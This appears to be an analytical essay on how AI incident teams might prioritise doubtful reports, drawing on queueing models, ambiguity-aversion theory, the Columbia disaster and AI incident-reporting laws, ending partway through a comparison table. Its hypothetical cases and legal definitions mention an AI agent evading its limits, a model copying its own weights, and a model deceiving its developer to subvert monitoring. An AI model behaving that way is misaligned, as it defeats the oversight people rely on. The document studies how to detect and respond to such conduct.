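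*Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (van der Zee and Theil, 1961) recommends putting uncertain cases in a "mixed" group of their own, between the high-priority and low-priority groups. A case belongs in the mixed group if its probability of being important falls within a certain interval, whose limits depend on how fast cases arrive and how long they take to handle.

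None of these rules lets the team find out more before ranking. In *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022) modeled a single worker who can either deal with a case straight away or first take a preliminary look, which takes time and may give the wrong answer. Looking at every case was better than looking at none only when the workload was moderate. Under a light load, cases wait so briefly that their order hardly matters, and under a heavy load, the time spent looking makes everyone wait longer. Looking first helped more when the looks were quick and when the two types of case differed greatly in importance.

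Their formula gives a simple limit when looks are always accurate, all cases take equally long to handle, and delaying unimportant cases does no harm. A look can then be worthwhile only if it takes less than a fraction 1 − p of the time for a full response, where p is the probability that the case is important. That limit is 95% of the full response time for B, which has a 5% probability of being important, and half the full response time for C, which has a 50% probability.

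The finding about heavy loads applies only partly to incident triage. In the model, the worker eventually handles every case in full, so a quick look always adds work. An incident team, however, can close a report once it proves false. If the team would otherwise respond to every report in full, quick looks would shorten its queue and help most when it was busiest. If it would otherwise ignore most reports, quick looks would add to its work, as they do in the model. Sun and colleagues also cite evidence from radiologists, who sometimes review their waiting cases to decide which to read first. The benefit of reordering did not always make up for the time spent searching.

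A team also has to decide when to stop investigating. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models a worker who runs a series of imperfect tests on each case while other cases wait. The worker should keep testing as long as the estimated probability stays within an interval, much like the one between Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds. The interval should shrink as the queue grows, so the worker should settle for less certainty about each case.

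Another result counts against giving doubtful reports more attention. The interval also shrinks when the types are hardest to tell apart at the outset, that is, when the initial probability is close to the point where the worker would be indifferent between the two diagnoses. One plausible explanation is that the other cases in the queue are just as doubtful, so an hour spent on this one delays equally useful work on the next. If a new AI model produced a hundred puzzling reports in a week, the team should probably spend less time on each than it would on a single puzzling report in a quiet month.

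People don't adjust to the queue this well on their own. In *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Kremer and de Véricourt tested a similar model in laboratory experiments. Participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and more testing would have caused little delay. When the queue was long, they kept testing when they should have decided without a test or without waiting for its result. Their diagnoses were less accurate and congestion was higher than under the best policy. An incident team could guard against both errors by setting a time limit for each investigation in advance, based on the size of the backlog.

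### The images of Columbia's wing

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows the risk of requiring strong evidence before investigating. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), a large piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank 81.9 seconds after liftoff on 16 January 2003 and struck the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and the engineers had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. The chair of the group that reviewed the film therefore asked a manager to obtain images of the wing in orbit, which the military could take.

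That same afternoon, managers officially shared their belief that the strike posed no safety issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* notes that no analysis had started.

A team of engineers then tried to estimate the damage without images. They used a mathematical model that had been tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the piece of foam measured about 1,200. The model predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick. The engineers judged that the real damage would be less severe, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small objects. But some parts of the wing were more vulnerable than others, and the engineers didn't know exactly where the foam had struck.

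Two more requests for images followed on the sixth day of the flight. One came from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team. He wrote that without better images the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with "no way to reduce uncertainty".

On the seventh day, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She didn't ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. A manager at a contractor told the engineers' co-leader that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They wanted images to assess the damage, but they first had to assess it without images to show that images were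 necessary. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The engineers' evidence was weak and might not have justified changing the mission. But managers required nearly as much evidence to take a picture as they would have needed to act on one. This raised the lower threshold close to the upper one, leaving almost no range of probabilities in which they would allow an investigation.

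A confidence discount does the same to report B if the team uses one score to choose both its responses and its investigations. Under the logarithmic discount described earlier, B scored 2.7 and ranked below a confirmed minor failure. Suppose the team receives 20 such screenshots a year, one of them is genuine, and the team never reaches any of them in the queue. It saves 100 units on investigations and 60 on one full response, but lets 1,000 units of harm occur. Its records will also contain no confirmed case of this kind, which will seem to justify the discount.

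Managers had a second reason for refusing the images. According to notes the board obtained, Ham explained that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Information has no value when no decision depends on it, so this would have been a good reason if it were true, but it was a guess. After the accident, NASA studied the question at the board's request and concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew. The plan was "challenging but feasible" and would have required flawless preparation. A repair in orbit was also possible, though NASA rated it as high risk. The managers also had not established what the images would cost or how sharp they would be. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

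The delay also reduced what the images could achieve. The board judged that a rescue was conceivable only if managers had established before the seventh day that the damage was potentially catastrophic. The first request came on the second day, which was early enough, but the cancellation came on the seventh. Images taken after that might have explained the accident without preventing it.

One disaster can't show how often such requests deserve approval. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without destroying them, and if engineers had asked for images each time, most would have shown damage that crews could survive. The argument for taking images is that the possible loss was large compared with the staff time and the interruption to the crew's experiments that imaging would have required.

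### When an answer is expensive or impossible

Images might not have settled the question. Carlisle Campbell, a NASA engineer who wanted them, wrote during the flight that even with images "we may not know the real effect of the damage". NASA's later study of a rescue assumed that the first images would be inconclusive and that astronauts would then have to inspect the wing on a spacewalk. AI incidents can be even harder to resolve, because the logs may never have recorded what the investigator needs.

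This objection limits the argument for investigating doubtful reports first. Suppose an investigation of B still costs 5 but may not produce an answer, in which case the team keeps its estimate of 5% and does nothing. The expected gain is 47 multiplied by the chance of an answer, so the investigation is worthwhile if that chance is above 11%. For C, the chance must be above 25%. A large possible harm therefore justifies trying even when success is unlikely. However, a perfect answer about B is worth only 47, so the team should not begin an investigation that it expects to cost more than that.

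A partial answer may be useless. For example, a check might lower the estimate for B to 3% one time in five and otherwise raise it to 5.5%. Both figures are below the 6% needed for a full response, so the team would do nothing whatever the check showed. If its only choice is whether to make a full response, it should skip the check. Before an investigation starts, someone should be able to name a possible finding that would change the team's decision.

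Investigations can also become impossible while a report waits. If B's logs disappear in a week and the chance of an answer then falls from 100% to 20%, the value of investigating drops from 42 to about 4. Saving the logs today is therefore worth almost 38, even if nobody has time to read them yet. The team can prioritize saving them without deciding where the full investigation belongs in the queue.

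Another weakness of ranking by the value of information is that it rewards extravagant claims. Suppose a report alleges a harm of 1,000,000 and has a one in 10,000 chance of being true. The team would gain 40 on average by responding at once and about 95 by investigating first, so investigating is worth about 55, more than B's 42. The remedy discussed earlier, assigning lower probabilities to larger claims, is hard to apply because the team's records will rarely contain enough cases to estimate probabilities this small.

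A very quick first check reduces the damage. Suppose the check takes 0.5 units of effort, discards four out of five false reports and never discards a real one, and the team fully investigates only what remains. For reports like B, the average effort falls from 5 to 1.7, and the lower threshold falls from about 0.5% to 0.16%, close to the bottom of the team's range. Researchers who collect reports of AI systems scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own, have used a similar two-stage screen. The screen works only if the first check keeps nearly all the real reports. If it discarded half of them, the expected gain from an answer about B would fall from 47 to 23.5, a loss far larger than the effort saved.

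For some reports, no practical investigation will provide an answer, and the team has to choose a response using the evidence it has. At 5%, B justifies an hour's pause but not a full response. That choice would be easy to defend if the 5% came from a long record of similar screenshots, but the 5% is a guess within a range that extends to 20%, where a full response would be worthwhile.

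## What ambiguity aversion recommends

A team that ranks by expected harm treats a guessed 5% like a measured 5%. Many people think a guess calls for more caution. Decision theorists call this attitude ambiguity aversion and have built rules that express it. Under some of these rules, report B, the unverified screenshot, ranks ahead of report C and justifies a full response. But the same rules can count against responding when the team doubts that the response will work.

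### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard illustration. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player bets on a colour and wins $100 for drawing it.

Most people Ellsberg asked didn't care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the known urn for either colour. No set of probabilities can explain this. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, yet the two chances must add up to 100%. Many people still chose the known urn when only 49 of its balls would win, so they were willing to accept a slightly lower expected payout to avoid the unknown odds.

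Ellsberg concluded that people consider the quality of their information as well as the size and likelihood of a prize. He called a situation ambiguous when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Report B meets all three conditions, since the team has only one picture, it came from a stranger, and colleagues disagree about it.

Ignoring report B is like betting on the unknown urn, because the result depends on a rate of genuine screenshots that nobody knows, while ignoring report C is like betting on the known urn. Responding fully to B replaces the bet with a fixed loss of 60, so an ambiguity-averse team has a reason to respond to B that doesn't apply to C.

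### Judging by the worst plausible probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this attitude into a formal rule, which they published in a journal in 1989. Instead of one probability for each event, the decision maker has a set of plausible ones. The value of an option f is

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of plausible probability distributions, u measures how good each outcome is, and E_P is the average calculated with the distribution P. In words, the decision maker calculates each option's expected value under every plausible distribution, keeps the lowest result, and chooses the option for which that result is highest. For losses, this means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

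| Report | Plausible probability | Expected loss if ignored, best guess | Expected loss if ignored, worst case | Loss with a full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 0.1% to 20% | 50 | 200 | 60 |
| C | 50% | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Under maxmin, B ranks first and is the only report that justifies a full response. The rule uses the worst probability, not the worst outcome (for B, a loss of 1,000).

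Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet a short list of conditions behaves as if they were following this rule with some set C. One condition is that hedging never makes things worse. Someone who bets half the prize on each colour in the unknown urn gets $50 whichever ball they draw, so their payoff doesn't depend on the unknown odds.

Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule that gives some weight to the best guess:

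weight × best-guess value + (1 − weight) × worst-case value.

The weight, between 0 and 1, reflects confidence in the best guess. With a weight of 0.5, ignoring B counts as a loss of 125. A full response is worthwhile at any weight below about 0.93, so even slight ambiguity aversion justifies one, because the best guess of 5% is already close to the 6% threshold for responding. If a full response cost 150 instead of 60, the weight would have to be below one third to justify it.

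### Weighing every plausible probability

Maxmin ignores how likely each probability in the set is. The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, takes this into account. Its formula, for a finite list of possible distributions, is

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)]),

where μ(P) is the decision maker's belief that P is the right distribution, and φ is a function that expresses their attitude to ambiguity. They calculate the expected value under each distribution, apply φ to it, and average the results using μ as weights. If φ is a straight line, the result is ordinary expected value. If φ curves so that bad expected values count for more than their size, the decision maker is ambiguity-averse.

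The team from earlier sees a 75% chance that 0.1% of such screenshots are genuine and a 25% chance that 19.7% are, so the expected loss from ignoring B is either 1 or 197. One way to give the larger loss more weight is to average the squares of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities, and take the square root, which gives 98.5. Using a higher power and its matching root expresses stronger aversion to ambiguity.

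| How the team combines 1 and 197 | Sure loss as bad as ignoring B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 50 |
| Average of squares, then the square root | 98.5 |
| Average of tenth powers, then the tenth root | 171.5 |
| Worst case only (maxmin) | 197 |

Report C stays at 50 in every row because its probability is known. Maxmin is the extreme case of the smooth model, with infinite ambiguity aversion.

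Klibanoff and colleagues think the main advantage of their model is that it separates what people believe from how they feel about not knowing. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputes this and uses a thought experiment to question the model's foundations. The separation is useful to a triage team even if the theory is imperfect, because an analyst can record how likely each possible rate is and a manager can decide separately how cautious to be.

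### When the response is the uncertain part

We have assumed so far that a full response averts all the harm. Suppose instead that the team knows B has a 10% chance of being genuine but doesn't know how well the response would work. Its best estimate is that the response would avert 90% of the harm, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

| Option | Expected loss, best estimate | Expected loss, worst case |
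|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Full response | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 + 100 = 160 |

A team that uses its best estimate should respond, but one that follows maxmin should do nothing. The harm, the cost of responding and the decision rule are the same as before, and only the source of the ambiguity has changed.

Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) proved a matching result for medicine in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*. Ambiguity aversion makes a decision maker more inclined to treat a patient when the diagnosis is ambiguous, and less inclined when the effects of the treatment are ambiguous.

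Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, explain the difference by how much each option's expected value could vary. When the diagnosis is ambiguous, treatment narrows the range of expected results. Similarly, ignoring B could have an expected loss from 1 to 200, while an effective response always has a loss of 60. When the treatment's effect is ambiguous, treatment widens the range. In the example above, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100, while the expected loss from responding could be from 60 to 160.

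AI incident teams may often face both kinds of ambiguity. If B's probability is again between 0.1% and 20% and the response might avert nothing, the worst case is 200 if the team ignores the report and 260 if it responds. A team that follows maxmin would never choose a response that might be useless, however large the alleged harm. It would respond at a cost of 60 only if it were sure of averting at least 30% of B's harm.

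Ambiguity aversion favours simple measures with predictable effects. The hour's pause discussed earlier adds a loss of 2 and averts 10% of the harm if the report is genuine. When B has a known 10% chance of being genuine, the pause leaves an expected loss of 92, compared with 100 for doing nothing and 160 in the worst case for the full response, whose effects are uncertain. A team might therefore pause an agent because of a doubtful report but hesitate to retrain it with a method that nobody has tested on this kind of failure.

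Ellsberg recognised that his rule favours familiar courses of action over new ones, because people usually know less about what a new one will do. He also warned that people may be deceiving themselves when they feel confident about the familiar option. If an AI agent has started evading its limits, its earlier behaviour is weak evidence about the current risk, even if leaving it running feels like the known option because the team did so yesterday.

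There is limited evidence that ambiguity aversion leads professionals to do too little. *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis* (2017) studied therapeutic inertia, the failure to step up treatment when a patient's condition calls for it. It occurred among 86.4% of neurologists who were highly averse to ambiguity about money, compared with 63.5% of the others. But the adjusted estimate was very imprecise, with the odds of inertia from 1.4 to 39 times as high in the highly averse group. Aversion to ambiguity about health, which seems closer to the treatment decision, had no clear association with inertia.

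### Adding an investigation

The choice between ignoring and responding leaves out investigating first, which the previous section favoured. This table compares the expected losses for B when a full response works perfectly and an investigation adds 5 to the loss.

| Option | Loss if 5% are genuine | Loss if 20% are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 50 | 200 |
| Investigate, with no harm lost to the delay | 8 | 17 |
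| Investigate, with half the harm lost to the delay | 33 | 117 |
| Respond at once | 60 | 60 |

If the delay does no harm, investigating is best in both columns, so ambiguity aversion doesn't change the decision. If the delay halves the harm the team can avert, a team using its best guess should still investigate, but a team that follows maxmin should respond at once. Ambiguity aversion therefore matters most when an incident is moving fast or when no investigation can settle the facts.

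Sevim and Felder found the same pattern when they added a diagnostic test to the medical problem. When the diagnosis is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion lowers both of Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds, so doctors should start testing at a lower probability of disease and also treat without testing at a lower one. It is unclear whether they would order more tests overall, because the interval between the thresholds may widen or narrow. When the treatment is ambiguous, both thresholds rise, which favours not treating.

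### How wide to draw the range

A maxmin ranking depends heavily on the highest probability the team considers plausible. B ranks above C if that probability is above 5%, and B justifies a full response if it is above 6%. An analyst who thinks up to 50% of such screenshots could be genuine would raise B's worst-case loss from 200 to 500 without any new evidence.

At the extreme, a team that can't rule out any probability for an unverified report would set its upper limit at 100%. The team would then rank reports by alleged harm alone, so whoever alleged the most harm would get priority. The earlier example of ten confirmed and ten unconfirmed incidents showed that this can avert less harm than ranking by expected harm.

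The team can't use Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem to decide where to draw the line, because the theorem takes a person's choices and derives the set of probabilities that would fit them. Nehring (2016) stresses that such theorems redescribe behaviour in a convenient form but don't explain it. Klibanoff and colleagues make the related criticism that the set may combine beliefs with attitudes. If a team widens its range from 10% to 20%, an outsider can't tell whether its evidence has become worse or its managers more cautious.

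The smooth model is less sensitive to remote possibilities than maxmin. Suppose the team adds a 0.1% chance that half of all such screenshots are genuine, and lowers the chance of the 0.1% rate to make room for it. The loss from ignoring B rises from 197 to 500 under maxmin, but from 98.5 to about 99.8 under the smooth model with the squares used above. However, the smooth model requires the team to say how likely each rate is, which the team may feel unable to do.

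A team that prefers maxmin could limit the problem by agreeing in advance how to set the range. It could, for example, use the lowest and highest rates it has observed in comparable classes of report, and require a written reason for going beyond them. A new kind of failure would have few comparable classes, so the team would still have to set much of its range by judgement.

### Refusing free information

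Another objection to ambiguity aversion is that it can lead people to contradict their own plans and even avoid learning relevant facts. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), a draft of their 2009 paper, shows this with an example about coloured balls that also applies to an AI incident.

Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's files. The cause could be a faulty tool, a planted instruction, or a goal the agent learned in training. The team knows the chance of a faulty tool is one third, but not how the remaining two thirds divide between the other causes. It has time for one of two repairs, each of which averts a harm of 90 if it works. The tool repair works if the cause is a faulty tool or a learned goal, and the instruction repair works if the cause is a planted instruction or a learned goal.

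The instruction repair has exactly a two-thirds chance of working, so it averts 60 on average. The tool repair's chance is anywhere from one third to 100%, so in the worst case it averts only 30 on average. A team that follows maxmin plans to use the instruction repair.

Now someone offers the team a free test that shows whether the agent had learned the goal in training. If it had, either repair will work. If it had not, the chance of a faulty tool is between one third and one, and the chance of a planted instruction is between zero and two thirds. The tool repair then has the better worst case, so the team would abandon its plan and switch to that repair.

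If the team foresees this before taking the test, it will expect to end up with the tool repair, whose worst case was 30, instead of the instruction repair, which was worth 60. It would therefore refuse the free test and even give up up to 30 units to avoid it. A team that used a single set of probabilities and updated it in the usual way would never have a reason to avoid a free test.

The team could instead stick to its original plan whatever the test showed. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people who do this can base decisions on sunk costs. In one of their examples, two people face the same remaining choice with the same information, but choose differently because one paid a fee earlier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think anyone who saw these consequences should be embarrassed and reconsider their aversion to ambiguity.

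Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), replies that the team in such a case dislikes losing the ability to commit to its plan, not the information itself. If it could bind itself in advance to a choice for each possible test result, free information would never make it worse off, because it could choose to ignore the result. Siniscalchi argues that a theory can't fully combine three features: complete freedom in how people feel about ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people always want to carry out. He considers giving up part of one an acceptable trade-off.

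In triage, the objection applies only when a test rules out one explanation but leaves the team less sure how to choose between the others. It doesn't apply to an investigation that establishes whether B is genuine, because a definite answer removes the ambiguity. Siniscalchi's reply suggests a safeguard, which is for the team to write down, before it runs the test, what it will do after each possible result.

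### Reasonable caution or a bias

An ambiguity-averse person accepts a slightly worse average in return for results that depend less on a guess. Even without tests or later choices, giving extra weight to the possibility that the true rate is 20% may look like counting the same doubt twice, because the team's best guess of 5% already includes that possibility. Ellsberg anticipated this objection and imagined a cautious person replying that they would trust their best guess "if we were betting with pennies", but want to know more when the stakes are high.

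Ellsberg also pointed out that many thoughtful people kept their preferences after he showed them the conflict with standard theory. One of them was Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms they were violating. Their persistence shows that the preference isn't merely an arithmetic slip, but people can persist in a mistake. Sevim and Felder cite experiments in which people avoided ambiguity about likely events but sought it for unlikely ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general principle of caution.

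Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people learn to distrust unknown odds when an opponent can manipulate those odds, then wrongly apply that lesson to urns that nobody has rigged. On this account, caution is reasonable when someone can influence the odds, as is often the case with AI incidents, which may involve a hoax or a cover-up. But a team that has evidence of either should adjust its estimate, lowering it for a hoax or raising it for a cover-up, as in the earlier example of the silent developer. It doesn't need a separate penalty for ambiguity.

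Gilboa and Marinacci are among the defenders of ambiguity aversion. Their *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011) surveys theories for beliefs that a single set of probabilities can't express. Sevim and Felder cite a later version of the survey for the view that people are right to be cautious about beliefs they chose somewhat arbitrarily. The 5% for report B is such a belief, since another analyst with the same information might have said 2% or 10%.

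A team handling many reports can rely on averages and ignore ambiguity if the errors in its estimates are unrelated, but a hundred screenshots of the same kind share one unknown rate. Suppose the team can't investigate them and has to respond to all or none. If the rate is 0.1%, responding to all of them loses about 5,900 units on average, and if it is 19.7%, responding gains about 13,700. With a 75% chance of the lower rate, the overall average is a loss of 1,000, but handling more reports doesn't narrow the gap between the two cases.

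The team can reduce the gap by learning as it goes. Suppose each full response reveals whether the report was real. The team could respond to the first 20 reports and stop if none is real. At the higher rate, it would stop this way only about 1% of the time. Over 100 reports, this policy gains about 2,400 units on average. A team with no aversion to ambiguity should also respond to the early reports because of what it would learn, so the value of information accounts for some of the apparent case for ambiguity aversion.

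Whether caution is justified also depends on who bears the burden. Sevim and Felder describe an argument by the economist Marc Fleurbaey that public regulators shouldn't let their own anxiety about uncertainty affect their decisions. A doctor may respect the wishes of an ambiguity-averse patient, but Sevim and Felder think doctors should ignore ambiguity aversion when other people pay for the treatment through public insurance. An incident team is usually more like the regulator, because spending time on one person's report leaves less time for other people's.

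Such a team can at least calculate what its caution costs. A full response to B costs 60 and averts an expected loss of 50, so on its best guess the team spends a net 10 to guard against the possibility that such screenshots are genuine more often than it thinks. If the response cost 150, the same protection would cost a net 100, enough for 20 investigations.

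## Precautionary rules and the proof they require

Two teams with the same evidence may treat a doubtful report differently because they tolerate different amounts of ambiguity. Legislators and regulators often prefer to settle in advance how much doubt is acceptable, using precautionary rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. Laws on reporting diseases, drug reactions and faulty medical devices contain such rules, but laws on AI incidents have adopted them only in part.

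### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The best-known precautionary rule is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, Manson (2002) identifies three parts of a precautionary rule. The harm condition states what damage the rule covers, the knowledge condition states how much evidence is enough, and the remedy states what to do. In Principle 15, the harm is serious or irreversible damage and the remedy is a cost-effective measure. The knowledge condition is incomplete because the principle rules out waiting for certainty but doesn't set a minimum level of evidence.

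Under Principle 15, lack of proof doesn't excuse inaction, but the principle doesn't require action regardless of cost. A team following it couldn't justify doing nothing about report B, the unverified screenshot, merely because nobody had proved the picture genuine. The team could still decline a full response, which costs 60 and averts an expected harm of 50. But it should pause the agent for an hour, because that costs 2 and averts an expected harm of 5.

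Other versions are stronger. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists issued in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would have to show that the screenshot was false or the agent harmless.

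### Gardiner's conditions for preparing for the worst

Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, defends maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. The maxmin rule for ambiguity uses the worst plausible probability, which for B gives an expected loss of 200 if the team does nothing. Gardiner's rule instead compares the worst outcome of doing nothing, a loss of 1,000, with a loss of 60 for a full response.

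Applied everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since nobody could cross a road. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which come from the philosopher John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
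- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Report C fails the first condition because the team knows its probability, so expected harm should determine its priority. Report B meets the first condition and arguably the fourth, since agents have evaded their limits before. Whether it meets the second depends on the team's workload, because the possible gain is the 60 units the team would save by ignoring a false report. A team with little else to do may not mind losing 60 units, but full responses to 20 such screenshots would take 1,200, and few teams could be indifferent to that. Maximin is therefore easier to defend for a single strange report than for a steady stream of them.

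The fourth condition also reintroduces probability. Calling an outcome realistic means its probability is not negligible, and two analysts may disagree about whether 0.1% is negligible. Under Gardiner's rule, a team doesn't have to estimate an exact probability, but it still has to decide which threats are too far-fetched to consider.

### Can a rule forbid every option?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that strong precautionary rules forbid both acting and not acting, because regulation creates risks too. Restricting nuclear power may increase coal burning, and strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but also deprives them of useful ones. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. They pay most attention to dangers that come to mind easily and to losses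 relative to the status quo.

Suppose the agent in B arranges deliveries of medicine. Leaving it running might harm people if the screenshot is genuine, and switching it off might leave patients without their medicine. A rule against any step that could cause serious harm would prohibit both.

Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, requires precautions to be proportional, which means meeting two conditions, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a rule must not recommend a precaution that the same rule would forbid because of its side effects. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

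Suppose a rule requires the team to prevent any harm of at least 500 units whose probability is above a fixed threshold. Ignoring B has a 5% chance of causing a harm of 1,000 units. Shutting the agent down for a week has a 3% chance of causing a medicine shortage, which is a harm of 800 units, while pausing it for an hour has a 0.1% chance of causing such a shortage.

| Bar | Ignore B | Shut down for a week | Pause for an hour and investigate |
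|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 4% | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With a bar of 1%, Sunstein's objection applies to the choice between ignoring and shutting down, but a milder measure is still available. With a bar of 4%, both precautions pass, and the pause is more efficient if it gives the team enough time to find out whether the report is real. With a bar of 10%, the rule requires nothing.

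Steel's test requires a team to use the same standard of proof for the danger an agent poses and the harm a response would cause. A team can't, for example, demand complete logs as proof that an agent is dangerous while accepting a manager's guess that an outage would be a disaster. The test doesn't determine how high the standard should be. The reply can still fail if every available measure carries a serious risk that meets the standard. The team then has to raise the standard or compare the harms directly.

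Sunstein later accepted a limited form of precaution. *Laws of Fear* (2005) supports attending to the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, provided regulators also consider the cost of the precautions. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how often those circumstances arise.

### Health rules that tolerate doubt

Filing a report is much less burdensome than closing a factory or withdrawing a drug, so health regulators have set low standards of proof for requiring reports, though each rule allows doubt about some facts and not others.

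Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries must always notify the WHO of even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza caused by a new subtype. The WHO's case definition for the new influenza requires a laboratory to confirm the virus but doesn't require evidence that the infected person is ill. The rule therefore requires strict proof of the cause but no proof of harm.

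For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. An unknown cause counts as a sign that an event is unusual, which makes it a reason to notify. But the questions are less useful to the team with report B, which doesn't know whether anything happened at all, whereas people assessing an outbreak usually know that patients are sick.

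Drug safety rules go further on causation. A patient or doctor may tell a manufacturer that a rash appeared after a new medicine, without saying whether the medicine caused it. European guidance treats such a spontaneous report as a suspected reaction unless the reporter specifically rules out a link. The company needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction before it must report the case. Serious reactions must be reported within 15 days and others within 90, and doubt about the cause doesn't extend either deadline.

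The EU's regulation on medical devices explicitly says that a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, within the normal deadline. The regulation also covers incidents that "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health, so it includes near misses.

These systems can accept such doubtful reports partly because they pool them. The European Medicines Agency's database receives well over a million reports of suspected drug reactions a year, and many describe coincidences. Analysts compare how often a reaction appears with one drug and with others, then examine the unusual combinations. A doubtful report can contribute to a pattern even if nobody establishes what happened to that patient. An AI incident database could work the same way for familiar failures, but the first report of a new kind of failure has no similar reports to be pooled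 with.

### What AI reporting rules require

The EU AI Act can require providers to report an incident before they have proved that their AI system caused it, but only if serious harm has occurred. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident once they have established a causal link to their system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, suspecting a link is enough. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that might have led to serious harm, but the final text excludes these near misses. So if report B describes a genuine evasion that has harmed nobody, the provider has no duty to report it, however good the evidence.

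The European Commission's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers developers of the most capable models who choose to sign it. It uses a similar standard for attribution, requiring signatories to report when they establish a causal relationship or suspect one "with reasonable likelihood". Its list of events is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to an outside system. Developers must report a breach within five days, even if it injures no one.

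California's SB 53 is stricter. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, defines four types of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
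- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone suffers harm. Some of the others require actual harm because of a late compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this requirement among several changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns.

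SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it and to explain why it qualifies. The law has no provision for suspected incidents. A screenshot alone can't show that catastrophic risk increased, so the incident in report B would become reportable only if an investigation confirmed it and showed how dangerous the evasion was. A developer that gave the screenshot the lowest priority might never learn that it had an incident to report.

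New York's RAISE Act requires less proof that an incident has occurred. Developers must report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning facts sufficient to establish "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Amendments in 2026 largely aligned the types of incident it covers with California's, so the law still excludes most events without harm. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. It recommends making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest.

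| Rule | What may remain in doubt | What the reporter must know |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, new influenza | Whether the infected person is ill | Which virus it is |
| WHO, unusual events | The cause | That an event meets two of the four criteria |
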